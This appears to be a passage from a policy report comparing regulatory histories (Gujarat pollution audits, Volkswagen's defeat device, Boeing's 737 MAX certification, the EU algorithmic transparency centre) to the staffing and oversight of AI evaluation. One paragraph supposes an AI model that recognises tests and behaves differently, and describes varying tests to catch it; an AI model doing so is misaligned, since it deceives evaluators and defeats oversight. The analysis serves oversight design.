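- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

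Towards the end, the colleges also checked plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported only 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys. The repeat measurements showed that 59% were over it, so the auditors had missed at least 88% of the violations. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. The auditors had apparently been writing down numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

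Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this false reporting by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly under the new ones, so better firms joining the scheme cannot explain the improvement. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' soot and dust readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

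About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the estimated reduction, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings.

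More honest reporting led plants to clean up, but the dirtiest plants did most of it, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits the Board's practice of reserving severe punishment mainly for large violations. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, fewer than 10% of the Board's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off its power, compared with more than 70% when a reading was above ten times the limit.

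Private firms did the audits in both groups, with the same access and legal powers, so these factors cannot explain the results. The reforms changed the auditors' incentives and gave them enough money to do the work. The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each part separately. But reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that this part had an effect of its own.

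The experiment is good evidence that private evaluators can become much more reliable without joining the regulator's staff. Even the people who repeated the measurements came from outside the Board. The experiment also suggests that accreditation and rotation may not be enough to fix conflicts of interest among AI evaluators, since Gujarat had both when its auditors were missing most violations.

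AI evaluation differs from these audits in two ways. The colleges measured the same chemicals at the same outlets with the same methods as the auditors. Two AI evaluators may get different results because they used different tasks or software, so a regulator that paid them for agreement might only teach them to copy each other's methods. Rechecks also deter less when evaluators do few jobs. If each job has a 20% chance of a recheck, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89% chance of facing at least one, while an evaluator who slants two has a 36% chance.

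The Gujarat auditors needed only about three days a year at each plant, far less than an embedded AI evaluator needs at a company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when getting to know a client takes a lot of work.

### More inspections by the regulator's own staff

The same team ran a second experiment in Gujarat alongside the first, this time with the Board's own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that they doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and assigned the extra inspections at random. Of these cases, this one comes closest to testing what happens when a regulator does more of its own checking.

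In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues reported that the plants selected for extra visits were more than twice as likely as the others to receive an inspection and a citation for breaking the rules. But the Board was no more likely to find extreme polluters, and plants only slightly improved their compliance.

Extra random inspections probably did little because the Board already had some idea which plants to inspect. When officials chose for themselves, they inspected half of the plants less than once a year but might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues built a statistical model of how the Board and the plants behaved, and estimated that inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate depends on the model as well as the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding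 about extra random inspections.

Government employees did the inspections in both groups, with the same legal powers and access to plants, so the experiment did not test whether public inspectors are better than private ones. It does show that a regulator can employ the inspectors, pay for twice as many visits and issue many more citations without much effect on the harm it is supposed to reduce. The result could be similar if the AI Office grew from 40 safety staff to 160 and the new staff mostly sent standard questionnaires.

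The Board also had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and judging by the model, better monitoring would have reduced emissions. An AI regulator's scientists could help similarly by identifying doubtful claims before anyone spends six weeks on a full evaluation. Some random checks would still be worthwhile, because they can find problems where officials don't expect them.

The Board supervised about 20,000 plants, so its main problem was choosing which ones to visit. Few companies build the most capable AI models, so the AI Office can keep in touch with all of them. Its harder choice is which model, risk and test to examine within each company. Understanding how the models work will help more with that choice than knowing which companies have behaved badly before.

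### Volkswagen and the California laboratory

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) had their own vehicle laboratories, but the cars passed the standard tests for years.

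Outsiders found Volkswagen's high diesel emissions before regulators did. The West Virginia Press Association reported that the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, had seen high emissions from diesel cars in Europe and wanted to know whether American models were cleaner. It commissioned researchers at West Virginia University, who fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) describes test routes through San Diego, Los Angeles and San Francisco with varied hills, weather and traffic. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) tested the cars in its laboratory as part of the same project.

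One of the cars, a Volkswagen Passat, also went from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Its emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, were 20 times the level CARB had measured beforehand, according to Autoblog's *Researcher how VW got caught* (2015). The other Volkswagen, a Jetta, also polluted far more than it should have. Autocar Professional's *How a university lab helped unearth the VW emissions scandal* reports that one of the two emitted 15 to 35 times the federal limit. The third car, a BMW, generally met the standard on the road, so the instruments were probably not at fault.

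The university had found a discrepancy but could not say what caused it. Volkswagen suggested one technical explanation after another, and CARB's technicians tested each in the laboratory. "Every time we kept on finding the same result," a CARB spokesman told ABC News. In December 2014 Volkswagen promised a fix. CARB tested repaired cars and found they still polluted too much.

CARB's engineers then repeatedly ran one part of the standard driving cycle, and the nitrogen oxide emissions kept rising, according to the letter CARB sent Volkswagen in September 2015. If the car's emissions controls had worked the same way throughout, its emissions should not have risen just because the test lasted longer than usual. CARB could try this because it had the equipment and staff who understood the engines, and no contract limited it to the standard test.

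Volkswagen admitted the deception in early September 2015, after the regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. On 18 September, the EPA issued a notice of violation covering nearly half a million cars (Yacobucci, 2015, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*). The scandal eventually involved 11 million cars worldwide. CARB's technical work continued after the admission because regulators had to judge the proposed repairs. CARB rejected Volkswagen's first recall plan in January 2016, according to the EPA's *California Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*.

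In-house laboratories neither prevented nor discovered Volkswagen's emissions fraud. The standard test was predictable, and regulators who ran it in their own laboratories got the same misleading results as everyone else. The California Air Resources Board's laboratory became useful once there was a specific suspicion, because its staff could rule out false explanations, design a new test and check the repair. West Virginia University, whose road tests had found the high emissions, might have been able to do the same work with enough money and time, but it could not have withheld certification from the 2016 models. The scientific evidence disproved Volkswagen's explanations, and the threat to its sales made it hard for the company to keep offering new ones.

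Funding probably also mattered to the discovery, since no manufacturer had paid for the road tests or could cancel them. The university's centre regularly works for manufacturers but still reported the result. The process was slow even with a good laboratory. LA Weekly's headline, *Why did it take California officials 18 months to act*, is a fair criticism, and several AI models might be released and replaced in that time.

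The closest AI parallel to Volkswagen's defeat device is a model that recognises a test and behaves differently. Evaluators can borrow the approach of the California Air Resources Board (CARB) by changing a test's length, setting or wording and checking whether the results change without good reason. But Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the deceptive software, so investigators could look for the code and the people responsible. An AI model might learn to behave differently during tests without anyone at the company intending or knowing about it.

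Access is another difference. The researchers could drive a car hundreds of miles away from its manufacturer, while most leading AI models run on the provider's computers, where the provider can record every prompt. The European Commission has the power to switch off some of that logging, which is meant to make testing more like a road test. Outsiders also cannot run a comparable test on an unreleased model, because nobody can rent one.

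### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017.

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. Boeing paid these employees, but they were supposed to represent the FAA when they checked that designs met the rules. The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* shows how much of the work moved to Boeing during the 737 MAX project.

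| Date | Certification plans | Delegated to Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2013 | 87 | 28 (32%) |
| Late 2016 | 91 | 79 (87%) |
| March 2017 | 91 | 91 (100%) |

By 2016, the plans Boeing held included those for flight controls and the stabiliser, which covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA had at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the agency delegated the final approval late in the process.

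By then Boeing had made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight. Some people at the FAA knew this, but not everyone who needed to. The next table combines findings from the Transportation Department's inspector general with those in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

| Information | Who had it | Who lacked it |
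|---|---|---|
| MCAS had become more powerful | Boeing and the FAA's test pilots | The FAA engineer who recommended delegating the review, and the FAA official who let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight manual |
| A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic" | Boeing, including four employees who represented the FAA | The FAA, as far as the committee could find |
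| A revised hazard assessment said that a reaction slower than ten seconds would be catastrophic | Boeing | The FAA |
| MCAS might activate repeatedly or respond to a faulty sensor | A Boeing employee who represented the FAA and raised the concern internally | The FAA |

Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. It treated the hazard assessment as an internal document and did not have to submit it. In 2013, Boeing staff had agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. One of the employees representing the FAA agreed to this plan.

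The committee's report, written by Democratic staff, is harsher than the Department of Transportation inspector general's, but the two agree on the main failures of communication. The inspector general also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. The failure was therefore partly in the rules, which relied on Boeing to say which changes were significant.

The FAA had few people to check Boeing's work. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reports that the agency's Boeing office had 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees did work the FAA had delegated to them, or about 32 for each person in the FAA office. The office's engineers were also under pressure to meet certification schedules.

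The FAA first did its own detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, after the first crash. It concluded that no one could have fully understood how the system worked from reading Boeing's safety assessment. The FAA's report was still in management review when the second aircraft crashed. Having an FAA engineer read Boeing's assessment in 2016 might therefore not have been enough, but a specialist with time to study it could have noticed what was unclear and asked about it, as the FAA did in 2019.

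Delegation only partly explains the 737 MAX disaster. It put important knowledge in the hands of FAA representatives paid by Boeing, and 39% of those who answered a 2016 Boeing survey reported "undue pressure". But the FAA's own test pilots also knew about the change to MCAS, and that did not help the agency's engineers. The House committee also describes FAA managers overruling their own specialists on the lightning protection of the Boeing 787, which shows that employing the right experts does not ensure that a regulator follows their advice.

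The FAA had the legal power to refuse to certify the 737 MAX, a stronger power than the AI Office has over a new model, but it lacked the information that would have given it a reason to refuse. Its formal right to see documents was of little use because nobody at the FAA knew which ones to ask for.

### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress let the FAA keep delegating work to manufacturers' employees but tried to make that work more independent. According to AVweb's summary, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act requires the FAA to approve each employee who does delegated work and to appoint safety advisers who stay in contact with them. In the text published by GovInfo, the approval rule covers people manufacturers select from January 2022 onward. Manufacturers must also set up formal safety management systems and analyse design changes more thoroughly.

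According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, the Act makes it unlawful to interfere with these employees' duties or put undue pressure on them. Supervisors who do so can face civil penalties, according to Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform*. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* describes a later policy that classes a design change as "major" if it appreciably affects an airworthiness characteristic, which should make it harder for a manufacturer to present a system like MCAS as minor.

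These measures mostly address incentives and access to information, and have less effect on who does the work. For the return of the 737 MAX, however, the FAA decided for itself whether the design changes met the rules instead of delegating those decisions, according to HSToday, and recertified the aircraft in November 2020 after 20 months on the ground. This is weak evidence of what the FAA could do for every new design, because it involved a single aircraft under worldwide scrutiny.

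The Act also ordered an independent review of Boeing. The expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit in ways that reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still affect unit members' pay and ranking for furloughs. Boeing can therefore still influence these employees, even if someone else approves them.

AI providers' safety teams are in a similar position to Boeing's representatives, since they write the reports that the AI Office reads while their employer decides their pay. However, they cannot approve a model on the Commission's behalf. The AI Act does not generally require certification before sale, so a provider can release a model while the Office is still reading the reports. A provider may also change a model several times a year, whereas an aircraft design stays much the same for years. Investigators can usually establish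 why an aircraft crashed, but someone harmed by a model may never find out that AI was involved.

### The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency

The Commission already has a scientific unit that supports enforcement of another technology law, the Digital Services Act. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, part of the Joint Research Centre, opened in Seville in April 2023, a few months before the largest online platforms had to start complying. Its data scientists, engineers and social scientists help officials assess platforms' risk reports and test the algorithms that decide what users see.

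The Commission can require platforms to explain their algorithms and give access to data. Large platforms, unlike AI providers, also pay an annual fee towards their supervision. On paper, this combination of scientists, access, money and legal powers is close to what critics of the AI Office want.

Very little in the public record can be traced to the centre's work. In its announcements, the Commission seldom says which findings came from the centre's tests and which came from lawyers, outside experts or the platform's own documents. The best-known results also needed little analysis of algorithms.

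| Case | Result | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | TikTok made a binding commitment in August 2024 to withdraw a rewards programme in the EU | Whether TikTok had submitted a risk assessment before launch |
| Temu | Preliminary findings in July 2025 about illegal products | Test purchases and Temu's risk assessment |
| X | A €120 million fine in December 2025, the first under the Act | What the blue check mark told users, how the advertising archive worked, and what data researchers could get |

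The centre may have helped with all of these, but a competent investigator could have gathered much of the evidence by using the service and reading documents. The TikTok Lite case took 105 days from opening to commitment. By contrast, the Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023, demanded internal documents about X's recommendation system in January 2025, and widened that part of the investigation a year later.

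Scientific units may do little for enforcement, or algorithmic cases may be harder and would have made no progress without scientists. The public evidence is consistent with both interpretations, because the Digital Services Act introduced the duties, the legal powers and the fee at roughly the same time as the centre opened, and no similar regulator without a centre exists for comparison. The Commission could make the centre's value easier to judge by stating, once a case closes, which findings relied on the centre's tests and whether the platform disputed them.

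The centre's position within the Commission may still be a useful model. Its scientists work for a different department from the officials who run the cases, which gives them some distance from enforcement decisions. The AI Office's safety unit is closer to those decisions, but its scientists can talk to the lawyers every day. A small office that needs quick answers probably benefits more from the second arrangement, and it can already call on the centre for particular tests.

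This is the closest comparison to AI because the institution, the courts and the political pressures are the same, but the technical problem is different. Millions of people already use a recommendation system, so investigators can measure what it shows them. Evaluators of an AI model often have to find out what it could do before anyone has used it that way.

### Who should do which part of the work

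*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein et al., 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, examines what made public or private auditors more suitable in each, and applies the findings to advanced AI. It then uses the same industries to estimate how much capacity a public body would need.

Three considerations favour public bodies: the size of the risk, the sensitivity of the information, and the cost of verifying what companies say. The study's conclusion is a division of labour. Applied to a model that might be able to break into company networks, it would look roughly like this:

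| Part of the work | Who should do it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical tests with grey-box or white-box access | Public body directly involved | Test a version without safeguards and examine its internal signals |
| Black-box tests | Private evaluators under public oversight | Attack the version on sale through an ordinary account |
| Governance and security audits | Private auditors under public oversight | Check who can approve a release and who can copy the model's parameters |

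The case for public testing is strongest where a private evaluator would need a company's most valuable secrets, because a public body has no competing clients and can be legally required to protect what it learns. Private firms already audit companies' management and computer security in many industries, so a regulator would gain less by building that capacity itself.

The histories above support parts of this division. University researchers caught Volkswagen with a black-box test, while the FAA suffered from leaving review of a safety-critical system to Boeing employees. But Gujarat shows why the condition "under public oversight" matters. Its private auditors had certificates, rotation rules and a regulator that could strike them off, yet they reported false numbers until someone other than the audited plants chose them, paid them properly and checked their work.

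Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies have extensive access to models and facilities, and that their capacity grow with the industry's risk, size and market concentration. They think a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US could need hundreds of employees for auditing, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. That is well above the roughly 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit, and could exceed the 160 staff that several think tanks have requested.

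The estimate suggests that 40 people may be far too few, but it is a poor basis for an exact target. AI regulators might need fewer staff than nuclear regulators, whose inspectors visit many physical sites over decades, because a few companies build most of the leading AI models and evaluators can automate much of the testing. But AI gains new abilities every few months, unlike nuclear reactors, which could increase the staff needed. The nine industries were also not a random sample, and countries may give large regulators to industries that were already dangerous, so comparing staff numbers cannot show how much safety each additional inspector provides.

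The recommendation does not specify whether the public body should be a regulator such as the AI Office or a separate institute such as the UK's AISI, and the reasons for preferring public testers apply to both. A separate institute would need a reliable way to pass its findings to the regulator. The FAA failed to get one important fact from its test pilots to its engineers, even though they all worked for the same agency.
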